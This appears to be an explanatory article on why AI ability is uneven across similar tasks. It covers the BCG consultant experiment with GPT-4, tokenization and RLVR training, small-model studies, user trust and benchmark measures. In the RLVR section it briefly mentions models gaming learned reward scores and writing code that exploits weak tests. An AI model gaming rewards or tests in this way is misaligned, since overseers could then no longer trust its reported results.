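# The jagged frontier: why AI does well at one task and fails at a similar one

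## What the jagged frontier is, and the experiment that named it

The jagged frontier is the uneven boundary between tasks that an AI system does well and tasks that it does not. These systems are mostly large language models, which developers first train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, introduced them to a wide public, and people who tried them at work soon found that the models' strengths differed from those of humans. A 2023 model could write a page of usable product ideas in seconds and then make mistakes in basic arithmetic.

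The jagged frontier is the boundary between tasks a given AI system can do well at a given date, which are inside it, and tasks the system cannot, which are outside. It is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides. "Similar" here means similar in difficulty to people; the tasks may have little else in common. If AI ability rose and fell with human ability, the frontier would be smooth. A system would manage everything up to some level of difficulty and fail at everything harder, and its users could guess which tasks to give it.

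Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues introduced the term "jagged frontier" in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), a working paper about an experiment with management consultants. Its abstract defined the frontier by what AI can do, with some tasks easy for it and others of seemingly similar difficulty beyond it. The journal version, published in 2026 under the same title, defines the frontier by how AI assistance affects people's performance, which improves on some tasks and worsens on others. This is a shift of emphasis, since the working paper's introduction already included a similar statement, but the two definitions can classify the same task differently. If a model fails at a task, and the user notices and does the work herself, the task is beyond the AI, but the AI has not harmed her performance. On the second definition, the frontier therefore depends on the user's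 judgement as well as on the model. The experiment compared people who had AI with people who did not, so its results bear most directly on the second definition.

The phrase caught on. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has spoken of "artificial jagged intelligence", and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls the pattern "jagged intelligence".

### How the experiment worked

The consultants came from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm that hires about 1% of its applicants. In the spring of 2023, 758 of them completed the experiment, about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level. They were early-career volunteers, and they had reason to try hard because honest effort counted towards their annual bonus and the firm gave the top 20% extra recognition.

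The researchers gave each participant one of two sets of tasks. 385 people worked on launching a new shoe, and 373 worked on a business case about a clothing company. Everyone first did a comparable task without AI, which provided a baseline for each person. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three conditions: no AI, access to GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), or access to GPT-4 plus an overview of how to prompt it, with short videos and documents. Because the assignment was random, differences between the three groups can be put down to the AI and the overview.

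BCG staff helped design both sets of tasks to resemble the consultants' ordinary work and be of comparable complexity. The researchers pretested the tasks several times to make sure that the shoe launch was inside GPT-4's frontier and the business case was outside it. The table gives the main results from the journal version, with times converted to minutes.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
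|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe launch: quality of answers (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe launch: share of questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe launch: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Business case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Business case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Business case: coherence of the memo (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

### Inside the frontier

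In the shoe launch task, participants had 90 minutes to answer 18 questions. They had to come up with at least ten ideas for a shoe in an underserved market, pick one, divide the market into segments, write slogans and a press release, and finally outline a long article. An executive at a large footwear company confirmed that the questions followed the steps his industry takes. Human graders scored each answer out of ten without knowing which ones came from AI users.

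AI users did better on every measure. They completed about 12% more of the questions and reached the last one about 25% sooner. The second figure measures only how quickly people got through the first 17 questions. Nobody was allowed to leave early, so they used the time they saved on the eighteenth.

The most widely repeated number from the study is a 40% gain in quality, which comes from the 2023 working paper. In the journal version, the gain is about 32%. The researchers do not explain the change in either version, but the grading differed. For the working paper, two graders drawn from BCG and from MBA students scored each answer, and the control group averaged 4.10. For the journal version, three MBA students scored each answer, and the control group averaged 4.38. Most of the drop from 40% to 32% comes from a smaller gap in points between AI users and the control group (about 1.4 instead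 of 1.65), and the rest comes from the control group's higher average. The results for completion, speed and correctness did not change.

The size of the gain depended a good deal on who graded the work and what they were asked to grade. It was 36% to 39% when design students with experience in footwear graded all 18 questions, and 12% to 14% when similar graders rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas. When GPT-4 was the grader, the gain was 17% to 19%. The direction of the effect is still about as secure as one experiment can make it.

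Weaker performers improved more. Dell'Acqua and colleagues divided the AI users by their scores on the baseline task and reported that the bottom half improved by 43% and the top half by 17%. The corresponding figures in Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the journal version, are 31% and 11%. Both pairs compare people with their own earlier scores, which exaggerates the difference, because some people in the bottom half had done unusually badly on the baseline task and would have improved the next time with or without AI. The pattern is also not universal. The journal version cites work by Otis and colleagues on small-business owners in Kenya, where the stronger performers benefited from AI advice and the weaker ones tended to do worse.

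The consultants got these gains largely by copying. For each answer, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found the closest text that GPT-4 had given that person and measured how much of it survived, on a scale from 0 (every character changed) to 1 (an exact copy). The most common average was about 0.87, which a person can reach by changing a few words. People who kept more of the AI's text also got better marks. The researchers caution that a high score doesn't necessarily mean someone had stopped thinking, since a person might spend several rounds improving the AI's draft before pasting it in. The measure does not distinguish this from copying without thought.

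The researchers also compared the shoe ideas by meaning and found that AI users' ideas were more alike, which the grades did not show. Their lists were better on average, but a firm that collected all of them would have had a narrower range to choose from.

### Outside the frontier

For the second group, the researchers wanted a task that consultants would do well and that GPT-4 would get wrong if someone simply pasted in the instructions. They started from the kind of case BCG uses in job interviews. Kleding, a fictional clothing company, has three brands, for men, women and children, and its chief executive wants to know which one to invest in to increase revenue. Participants received a spreadsheet of financial data for each brand and a file of interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write a memo of 500 to 750 words recommending a brand and suggesting ways to improve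 it.

The spreadsheet looked complete, and someone who relied on it alone would reach a definite answer. The interviews, however, contained subtle but clear details that changed what the numbers meant and pointed to a different brand. GPT-4 tended to give the wrong answer even when it had both the interviews and the data. According to Harvard Business School, it processed the surface figures correctly and missed the crucial point in the interviews.

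The right brand was chosen by 84.5% of the consultants without AI, 70.6% of those with GPT-4, and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the overview. Taken together, the AI users were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. This appears in the abstract of the journal version as "19% less likely", which understates the difference, because a fall of 19 points from 84.5% is a relative fall of about 23%. The share of wrong answers more than doubled, from about 15% without AI to about 35% with it.

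AI users' memos scored 18% to 25% higher for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence, as marked by BCG consultants and business students who had not been told the right answer. AI users scored higher even among people who had chosen the wrong brand. In that group, memos written without AI averaged 5.3, and AI users scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points more after adjustment for their background and baseline scores. This suggests an average of around 7 for wrong memos written with AI, compared with just under 6 for correct memos written without it. The comparison is rough because only about 20 people in the control group chose the wrong brand. A manager who judged these memos by how well they were argued would have had little chance of catching the mistakes, and might have preferred the wrong memos written with AI to correct ones written without it.

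The researchers attribute the fall in accuracy to overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output where one's own judgement would have been better. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The control group's results show that most of these consultants could solve the case on their own, and nobody had to use GPT-4's output. AI users also had time to go back to the interviews, since they spent about half an hour or less on a task for which they had an hour. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also report that the people who did badly with AI tended to adopt its output blindly and question it less. However, their published measure of copying covers only the shoe launch, so this claim is less well documented for the business case.

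People who were also given the prompting overview were right less often than those who had GPT-4 alone, and they finished sooner. The lower accuracy is harder to explain, because learning how to use the tool should have helped protect them against its mistakes. The gap is significant only at the 10% level, so it could be chance. On the shoe launch, the same overview had led people to keep more of the AI's text. The researchers suggest that it may have taught people to get better drafts, or it may have made them trust the drafts more. The business case fits the second explanation better, because better prompting should not have made people less accurate.

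### How far the result reaches

The experiment used 18 questions inside the frontier and a single case outside it. These tasks were not a sample of consulting work, although the results are often presented as if they showed that AI helps with some of that work and harms the rest. According to the working paper, the case outside the frontier was "designed so that GPT-4 would make an error". That is a reasonable way to find out what happens when people rely on a model that is wrong, but it doesn't measure how often consultants, or anyone else, will meet such a task in a normal week.

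Dell'Acqua and colleagues remark in the working paper that GPT-4 was so capable that they had difficulty designing a task on which skilled people would consistently beat it. If anything, this suggests that such tasks were hard to find, but it doesn't measure how common they are. The researchers needed a task that people would reliably get right and the model would reliably get wrong, within an hour and from two files. Plenty of real work on which AI is merely unreliable would not have qualified.

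The two tasks were also scored differently. Graders marked the shoe answers out of ten, while the main measure for the business case was whether the recommendation was right. The 32% gain and the 19-point loss are therefore in different units and can't be sensibly compared. The choice of measure also affects which side of the frontier a task seems to fall on. If the researchers had judged the business case only on the quality of the writing, as they judged much of the shoe launch, it would have looked like another success for AI. Some of the shoe answers may also have contained errors of substance that a general mark for quality did not reflect.

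The researchers answer that they assessed the work the way consulting firms do. Unlike a strategy case of this kind, a press release has no single correct version. They concede that subjective marks may be biased, and call this a key limitation. In response to the worry that polished AI prose had fooled the graders, they point to the design students, who found gains at least as large. The students' marks make it unlikely that the result depended on one group of graders, but they are still opinions and don't test whether the answers were right.

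The idea of a jagged frontier depends on the tasks being equally hard for people, and the evidence for that is the judgement of the people who designed them. The scores can't confirm it, because 4.38 out of ten on one task can't be compared with 84.5% correct on another. The best evidence of jaggedness in the study may be within the business case, where the same people used the same model on the same memo, and their writing improved while their analysis got worse. This is close to what the researchers mean when they say that a single workflow can straddle the frontier.

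The researchers preregistered the experiment by filing its design, outcomes and main analyses in advance, so that they could not choose them afterwards to suit the results. According to a note in the journal version, this plan included neither the "jagged frontier" framing nor a detailed description of the tasks. The measured effects keep most of the protection that preregistration gives, but the general picture of AI ability that the researchers drew from them is an interpretation and needs support from other evidence.

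The researchers accept the criticism that they tested only one task outside the frontier, calling this "an inherent limitation" of the design. They add that even one such task can lower overall performance if people rely too heavily on AI. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, because no participant worked on tasks from both sets. They did show that capable professionals, doing familiar work with money and reputation at stake, can do worse with an AI system than without one, even while producing more convincing documents.

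These results are for GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023. The journal version appeared almost three years later but includes results only for that model. The researchers acknowledge that any given task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. A later model might well account for what the interviews imply about the three brands, and the business case would then no longer be an example of a task outside the frontier.

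## Why training makes AI ability uneven

The BCG experiment found that GPT-4 helped consultants with one task and misled them on another, but it could not show why one model was so uneven. The most influential explanation comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a short post on X from July 2024, he used the title phrase for the "strange, unintuitive" fact that the best language models could solve complex maths problems yet struggle with very easy ones. A leading model had just given the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Models made nonsensical moves at tic-tac-toe, and GPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier", which has three. Models that could identify thousands of species of dogs and flowers from pictures could not tell whether two circles overlapped.

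These failures come from 2024 models and are a poor guide to what current models get wrong. The contrast with people is less dated. Karpathy wrote that in humans, knowledge and problem-solving tend to improve together from birth to adulthood, so a person who can do hard mathematics can almost certainly count letters.

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the BCG experiment, replied to the post that the 2023 paper had called this the "jagged frontier". O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reports that Karpathy answered that he might have come across the phrase before. The two terms are close in meaning, but "jagged intelligence" describes only the model, not its effect on the people who use it.

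### Why models miscounted letters

Before a language model receives text, software cuts it into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, and converts each token to a number. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the usual method, byte-pair encoding, picks tokens by how often they occur. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", according to *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025). The model therefore receives three numbers that don't show the letters in each token. To count the r's correctly, it must have learned that the first token contains one and the last contains two.

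This makes the task harder than it looks, but still possible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens. The vocabulary of tokens is finite, so a model could in principle store the count for each token and add up the counts for the tokens in a word.

Tokens also explain less of the error than the popular account suggests. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 or earlier. The models averaged 77% accuracy at counting how often a letter appeared in a word, and GPT-4o scored 89%. Accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (-0.05 on average). It correlated more strongly with the word's length (-0.21) and the number of times the letter appeared (-0.31). Tokens mattered more when models had to locate a letter. The models averaged only 32% on finding a letter's last position,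 and they did worse when the letter was inside a long token.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of small open models that had to give a count immediately, without writing out any steps. The models did about as well as guessing, even though a simple classifier could read the correct count from their early and middle layers. Components in the last layers lowered the probability of that count.

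By November 2025 the leading models gave the right answer when asked how many r's are in "strawberry", but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows the same models answering wrongly when the word was misspelled with an extra r or replaced with an invented word. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. The examples are a few screenshots, so they can't show how common the failures were, but they suggest that developers can fix a well-known failure without fixing similar ones.

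### Training on answers that a program can check

Until 2025, developers built most models in three stages. They pretrained a model to predict text, fine-tuned it on example answers, and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second model trained on people's preferences scores the first model's responses. *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) describes how laboratories then added a fourth major stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

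RLVR starts from problems with answers that a program can check. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a maths problem. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. For code, the program runs tests instead. In a simplified version of the most common training algorithm, each reward is then compared with the average. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes score 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, and the process repeats over many problems. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, as in the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Nobody has to show the model how to reason, because habits such as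 splitting a problem into parts or going back over a step become more common if they lead to right answers.

If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a particular problem in domains or styles of reasoning that are new to the model. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) also cites some evidence that RLVR mostly activates latent abilities the model already had. Both points suggest that RLVR widens existing differences, since it helps most with tasks the model can already sometimes do.

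Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* (November 2025) that a model can practise a task in this way only if it can start afresh, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each. Maths and programming meet all three conditions. Choosing a company's strategy meets none, because nobody can rerun the company's year thousands of times and no program can mark the result. (The BCG business case did have one right answer, so a developer could turn it into a training exercise, but most real decisions of that kind have no answer to check against.) On tasks that can't be checked automatically, models have to improve through imitation or through generalisation from other training, and Karpathy expects progress on them to lag.

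Checkable rewards also allow longer training because they are harder to game. When a learned model gives the scores, the model being trained can find responses that score well without being good. Karpathy goes too far in calling the rewards in RLVR "non-gameable", since a model can write code that exploits weak tests. He attributes most of the progress of 2025 to labs running RLVR for much longer.

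A controlled experiment in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this account and complicates the rest. The researchers trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised maths, scored by an automatic checker, and another practised open-ended conversation, scored by a reward model.

| Score (%) | Before training | Maths with a checker | Conversation with a reward model |
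|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Programming problems | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Conversation (win rate) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

The copy trained with a checker fell well short in conversation, as one would expect from Karpathy's account. But the copy trained on conversation did almost as well at maths without ever seeing a reference answer. At this scale, most of the gain did not require a checker. Most of the improvement in maths and code also came within the first 1,000 prompts, so both kinds of training may have been bringing out abilities the original model nearly had. Karpathy's argument concerns far longer runs, and the copy trained with a checker did slightly better on the hardest competition problems (14.3% against 11.7%). Still, a model's strength in maths does not by itself prove that checkable rewards produced it.

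### Ghosts, chess and the car wash

Karpathy describes training language models as summoning "ghosts" rather than raising animals. Evolution shaped human brains for survival in a tribe, while developers train models to imitate human text, collect rewards in maths puzzles and win users' votes, so there is little reason to expect both to have the same strengths. He adds that human intelligence is jagged too, in its own way. Models look uneven partly because people judge them by human abilities.

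In an April 2026 talk, Karpathy (2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*) said that ability depends both on whether a task is verifiable and on whether "labs care" enough to train for it. His example was chess, at which models improved a great deal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He attributes much of that improvement to someone at OpenAI deciding to add a large amount of chess data to pretraining, though some people took it as a sign of general progress. Many other verifiable tasks never get this attention because they are worth less money.

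His newer example of a failure is the question of whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Leading models might recommend walking because it is so close, even though the car has to get there too. The same models could reorganise a 100,000-line codebase. Laboratories had good reason to train models on programming, because it is valuable and its results can be checked, but little reason to train them on questions about trips to the car wash.

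The post that accompanied the talk gives a rough formula in which a spike in capability equals verifiability times training attention times data coverage times economic value. The formula comes from a summary that an AI model wrote and Karpathy published. It is best read as a heuristic, since none of the four factors has a unit. Economic value works largely by attracting training attention, so the formula partly counts it twice, and chess was a spike despite having little economic value. Karpathy was also describing the laboratories from outside then. He joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人*.

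### What two small models add

Outsiders rarely know what went into a leading model's training, so Karpathy's account is hard to test directly. Researchers can instead train small models on data they control completely.

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. A conventional program solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and Bhatia wrote each solution as a sentence, with the starting board followed by the moves. The trained model solved all but two of 3,000 new boards. It can't have memorised the solutions, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move away from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move.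 It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

This happened because of the boards used in training. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million examples probably included none that started there. The model had correctly produced the final move of a solution many times, but only at the end of a long sequence. Boards that are easy for people were therefore the least familiar to the model, so unlike a human learner, it solved hard boards but failed on easy ones.

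A small model can also reveal causes other than rarity. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) describes a game in which one computation depends on another. In each round, a network sees a board with four weights placed in five slots. The first computation adds up the weights in each slot. The second predicts what kind of board will come next, using the total in slot 1 and a hidden switch that earlier boards turn on or off. Tsiokos trained networks on the prediction alone, then used a simple classifier to try to recover each slot's total from their internal states.

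The classifier's accuracy on slot 1, which the prediction needs, rose from 26–37% before training to 97–98% after. Its accuracy on the other four slots fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. A more flexible classifier still reached about 38% on those slots, so the information was harder to read but not gone. In a variant of the game where any slot could matter, the classifier could read all five totals after training, with 88–95% accuracy. The networks had learned roughly as much of the first computation as the second one required.

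They were not fully reliable even there. Their average error was tiny, but on some specially built sequences the error was as large as the whole difference between the switch being on and off. Mistakes on individual boards clustered where the slot 1 total was close to a cutoff between categories, and training on more of these borderline boards did not consistently fix the mistakes. Tsiokos also trained networks to output the totals, and some still chose the wrong category when their own totals pointed to the right one. When he fed those totals into the prediction, mistakes fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17. The training data was the same, so gaps in it can't explain the improvement. This resembles what Datta and colleagues found in letter counting, where the model contained the correct count but still gave a wrong answer.

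Experiments like these can show that a narrow set of examples, or an objective that needs only part of a skill, can be enough to produce a system that does hard things and fails at easy ones. They can't show how much of the unevenness in a leading model has the same causes. Tsiokos trained three networks per condition, each with about 40,000 parameters, on one family of games. He calls the extension to larger systems "a test to run". Large models learn from far more varied data, go through several stages of training, and can write out their working or run code. The car-wash mistake might well be a case of Bhatia's effect, since people seldom write down that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, but nobody has demonstrated this.

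### Are whole faculties missing?

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that models fail oddly on particular tasks because they lack a set of general faculties. The most important for their argument is metacognition, which means monitoring one's own performance and changing course when it goes badly. Their list also includes flexibility, continued learning, finding new explanations, social reasoning and common sense, and emotional intelligence. Models trained on text get little chance to learn these processes, because text records what people concluded much more fully than how they noticed a mistake. The paper attributes the problem to this missing data rather than to the models' architecture.

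Their main example is a web app for practising chess. They asked three leading models of late 2025, ten times each, to build one with three positions in which the player can checkmate in a single move. The models could program a board with draggable pieces, but most often failed by supplying invalid positions. In separate sessions, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept proposing bad positions despite repeated feedback from the researchers, and did not check them with the chess library it had already imported.

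Mineault and colleagues also look at how success falls as tasks get longer. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long it takes a person, grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours. The length it completes 80% of the time stayed at about a fifth of that. This ratio would be about 0.3 if the risk of a fatal mistake were constant throughout a task. For people it is 0.04, which means that those who get through the early part of a task rarely fail later. Mineault and colleagues take this as a sign that people catch and repair their own errors. But a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce a similar pattern without any self-correction, because the weaker ones would fail early.

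Karpathy's first explanation was close to theirs. In 2024 he thought the biggest problem was that models lacked "cognitive self-knowledge", and that better training could supply it. His later explanation relies much less on any general ability.

### Where the explanations conflict

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, attempt a general mathematical account of how training makes abilities uneven. In their account, each training update has a limited effect, which is divided among many abilities. They define an ability's share by how far the updates move that ability, so the claim that uneven shares give uneven gains is nearly true by definition. Their treatment of how abilities affect each other is more informative. Training one ability can help or harm another, and unevenness should be worst where training is concentrated and little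 of it carries over to other abilities.

The other accounts also differ mainly on how much carries over from one task to another. If Karpathy is right, models will stop failing the car-wash question once laboratories care about it, as happened with "strawberry", but may stay weak on nearby questions that nobody has trained them on. Bhatia's result suggests that failures will occur wherever inputs are rare in training, even when those inputs are very easy. Tsiokos's result suggests that some failures will remain even where examples are plentiful. If Mineault and colleagues are right, fixing single tasks will help little, because poor self-monitoring will keep causing failures even in a model's strongest subjects. The chess app supports their account, since programming is the subject that laboratories train most heavily. Karpathy could reply that rewarding a model for working code does not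 reward it for valid chess positions.

That reply shows a weakness in his account, because almost any failure can be attributed afterwards to something missing from the training, and outsiders can't check whether it was. The missing-faculties account has a similar problem, because it is easy to call a failure a lapse of metacognition once it has happened. That account may also list too many missing faculties. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of mathematical research by an internal model, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to find new ideas, although mathematics is also the field where answers are easiest to check.

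The sharpest disagreement is over how models could learn to monitor themselves. Mineault and colleagues want to train them on records of human thinking, such as eye-tracking, people reasoning aloud and brain activity, and propose about 500 hours of data as a first milestone. But Karpathy reports that models in RLVR already learn to go back and forth over a problem without such records, because doing so earns rewards. Nobody has settled whether a habit of checking learned in maths carries over to tasks that no program can mark. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on maths alone raised the programming score by 24 points, so some skills do carry over, at least between two subjects with checkable answers.

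## Judging what an AI can do and when to rely on it

Anyone who wants to use an AI model has to guess what it can do from a limited number of tries. A manager who has seen a colleague solve differential equations has little reason to test their addition, but a language model that solves the same equations may still get addition wrong.

### How people generalise from an AI's answers

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people make these guesses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule).

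For most pairs of questions picked at random, seeing the AI's answer to one question did not change people's confidence that it could answer the other. The revisions people did make were regular enough for a small language model to predict many of them. The model predicted that people revise their confidence 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. A right answer to an easy question about colours should barely raise people's confidence that the AI can answer a hard chemistry question, while a wrong answer should lower it.

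That is a sensible way to judge a person, but it leads people to trust a model too little when the model miscounts letters but knows a lot of chemistry. In the study, people also trusted models too much. Those who saw a model answer an economics calculation correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, got the economics calculation right and the basic arithmetic wrong.

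Mistakes like this can make the more capable of two models the worse one to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The first model's user gives it only arithmetic and sees no errors. But a user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems may hand it all their mathematics, including the single-variable problems it gets wrong.

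The researchers then compared people's predicted expectations with the real answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers had equal weight, the expectations fitted GPT-4 best. When a wrong answer had 99 times the weight of a right one, GPT-4 came last, with a score of 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. With that weighting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong, and isn't affected by how many there were. The result therefore shows only that people doubted GPT-4 slightly less on the questions it got wrong, not that GPT-4 would do more harm. These models are now old, and people's expectations may have changed since, as the researchers warned they might.

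### Average quality and local reliability

A user can look up how well a model does on average, but needs to know its local reliability, which is how often it is right on the particular kind of task at hand. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, works out mathematically what happens to users who know only the average.

He starts with a bridge where half of the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. Someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they can accept an average of up to 6 metres, they would wrongly decide to cross based on the 5-metre figure. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

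In the full model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answers at random points, with an average of r points per unit of length. Between these points the right answer wanders unpredictably, and its variance grows by s per unit of length (Gans sets s to 1). The AI makes the best available guess by drawing a straight line between the two nearest answers it knows. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length L, the expected squared error is

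s × d × (L − d) / L

The error is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle, where it reaches sL/4. The average of d × (L − d) over the gap is L²/2 − L²/3 = L²/6, so the mean error is sL/6.

The average gap has length 1/r, which suggests a typical error of s/(6r). But a gap three times as long contains three times as many tasks, so a random task is more likely to fall in a long gap. The average length of the gap a task falls in is the mean of L² divided by the mean of L, where L is the gap length. For random points these means are 2/r² and 1/r, which gives 2/r. The expected error of a random task is therefore s/(3r), twice the error suggested by the average gap. With ten known points per unit of length and s = 1, the average user meets an error of about 0.033, compared with about 0.017 when averaging over gaps.

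The doubling depends on the assumptions. If the known points were evenly spaced, all gaps would be the same length and the two averages would be equal. A benchmark would also give the correct figure if its tasks were a random sample of what users ask, but it will overstate performance if too many of its tasks come from areas that the training covered well. That seems a real risk, since tasks with checkable answers are convenient for both training and testing a model.

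More knowledge lowers the average error without making the coverage more even. Doubling r halves the average gap and therefore the average error, but the standard deviation of the gaps still equals their mean. On the bridge, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and 80% of the walk is still on the longer ones. More tasks now fall within any fixed tolerance for error, but some still have several times the average error, and the user still can't tell which. Gans also assumes that new knowledge is equally likely to land anywhere. If laboratories mostly add it where models are already strong, the largest gaps may hardly shrink.

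The model can also be used to estimate the value of knowing where the gaps are. Suppose a perfect answer is worth 1 to the user, doing without AI is worth 0, and the value of an AI answer falls steadily as its expected error rises, reaching 0 when that error equals the user's tolerance, q. A user who can't tell which tasks the AI is reliable on should use it only if q is at least s/(3r). If q is exactly s/(3r), the gains from good answers and the losses from bad ones cancel out, so using the AI for everything is no better on average than doing without it. By Gans's formulas, a user with that same tolerance who could see the expected error of each task would rely on the AI for roughly 60% of tasks and gain about a third of the value of a perfect answer per task, averaged over all tasks.

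People have to discover the gaps through use, and Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways at once. His paper is theoretical, and nobody has measured r or s for a real model. Its main practical lesson is that an AI system that isn't worth using for everything may still be very useful to someone who knows when not to use it, and this doesn't depend on the values of r and s.

### Measuring a model's unevenness

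Developers could make that easier by publishing where their models are strong and weak. The Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "jaggedness profile" that compares a model with people on each of a set of tasks. Each task gets a z-score, which is how far the model scores above or below the average person or expert, measured in standard deviations of the human scores. The paper caps z-scores at 3 in either direction so that one extreme result doesn't dominate. The standard deviation of a model's z-scores is its "jaggedness index".

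Their worked example uses a mathematics competition, AIME 2025, and a set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Maths z-score | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual puzzles score | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | 75% |
| Visual puzzles z-score | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

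Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 in maths, which is 6.96 above the human average. Dividing that difference by 3.5 gives a z-score of 1.99. The average of the model's two z-scores is 0.49, and each is about 1.5 away from that average, so its index is 1.50. An index of 0 would mean that a model was equally far above or below people on every task, however good or bad it was. By this measure, the newer Gemini is stronger and its performance is more even across tasks.

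Some of that smoothing comes from the test. The maximum AIME score is 15, a z-score of 2.5, so Gemini 3 Pro had almost no room to improve in maths. Any later progress on the visual puzzles would lower the index further, even if the model's real lead in maths were growing. The cap at 3 has the same effect, so a model far above people on every task would appear perfectly smooth. The two human averages also come from different kinds of people, since the maths figure describes strong students who enter competitions. Morris and colleagues present the numbers only to illustrate the method.

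For someone choosing a tool, the profile is more useful than the index because it shows where the weaknesses are. Even a profile may be too coarse. Morris and colleagues consider ten to twenty categories manageable, but the consultants' business case went wrong at one step of a task that would fall under business analysis on any such list. Morris and colleagues also distinguish measured jaggedness from the jaggedness users perceive, which depends on how well they write prompts and what they use the model for. They warn that people who see a model excel in one area may overestimate its lowest level of ability elsewhere.

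### A visual test that people find easy

In July 2026 the gap between a model's best and worst abilities could still be very large. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a benchmark of 85 questions about pictures, five for each of 17 kinds of task. One task is to follow a tangled rope and list the labelled points along it. Another is to count separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph, and a third is to work out which two openings of a maze connect. The researchers wanted tasks that people solve by looking back at the picture repeatedly, and that nobody could answer from a short description of it.

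Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per question. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 questions and failed every question in 11 of the 17 kinds of task. Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and coding, solved 3. When models had to trace a path through a picture, they usually lost it within the first step or two. Longer reasoning helped little. Moving GPT-5.5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting raised its score from 2 questions to 9, but also raised the cost nearly a hundredfold. It could answer 2 questions without seeing the pictures.

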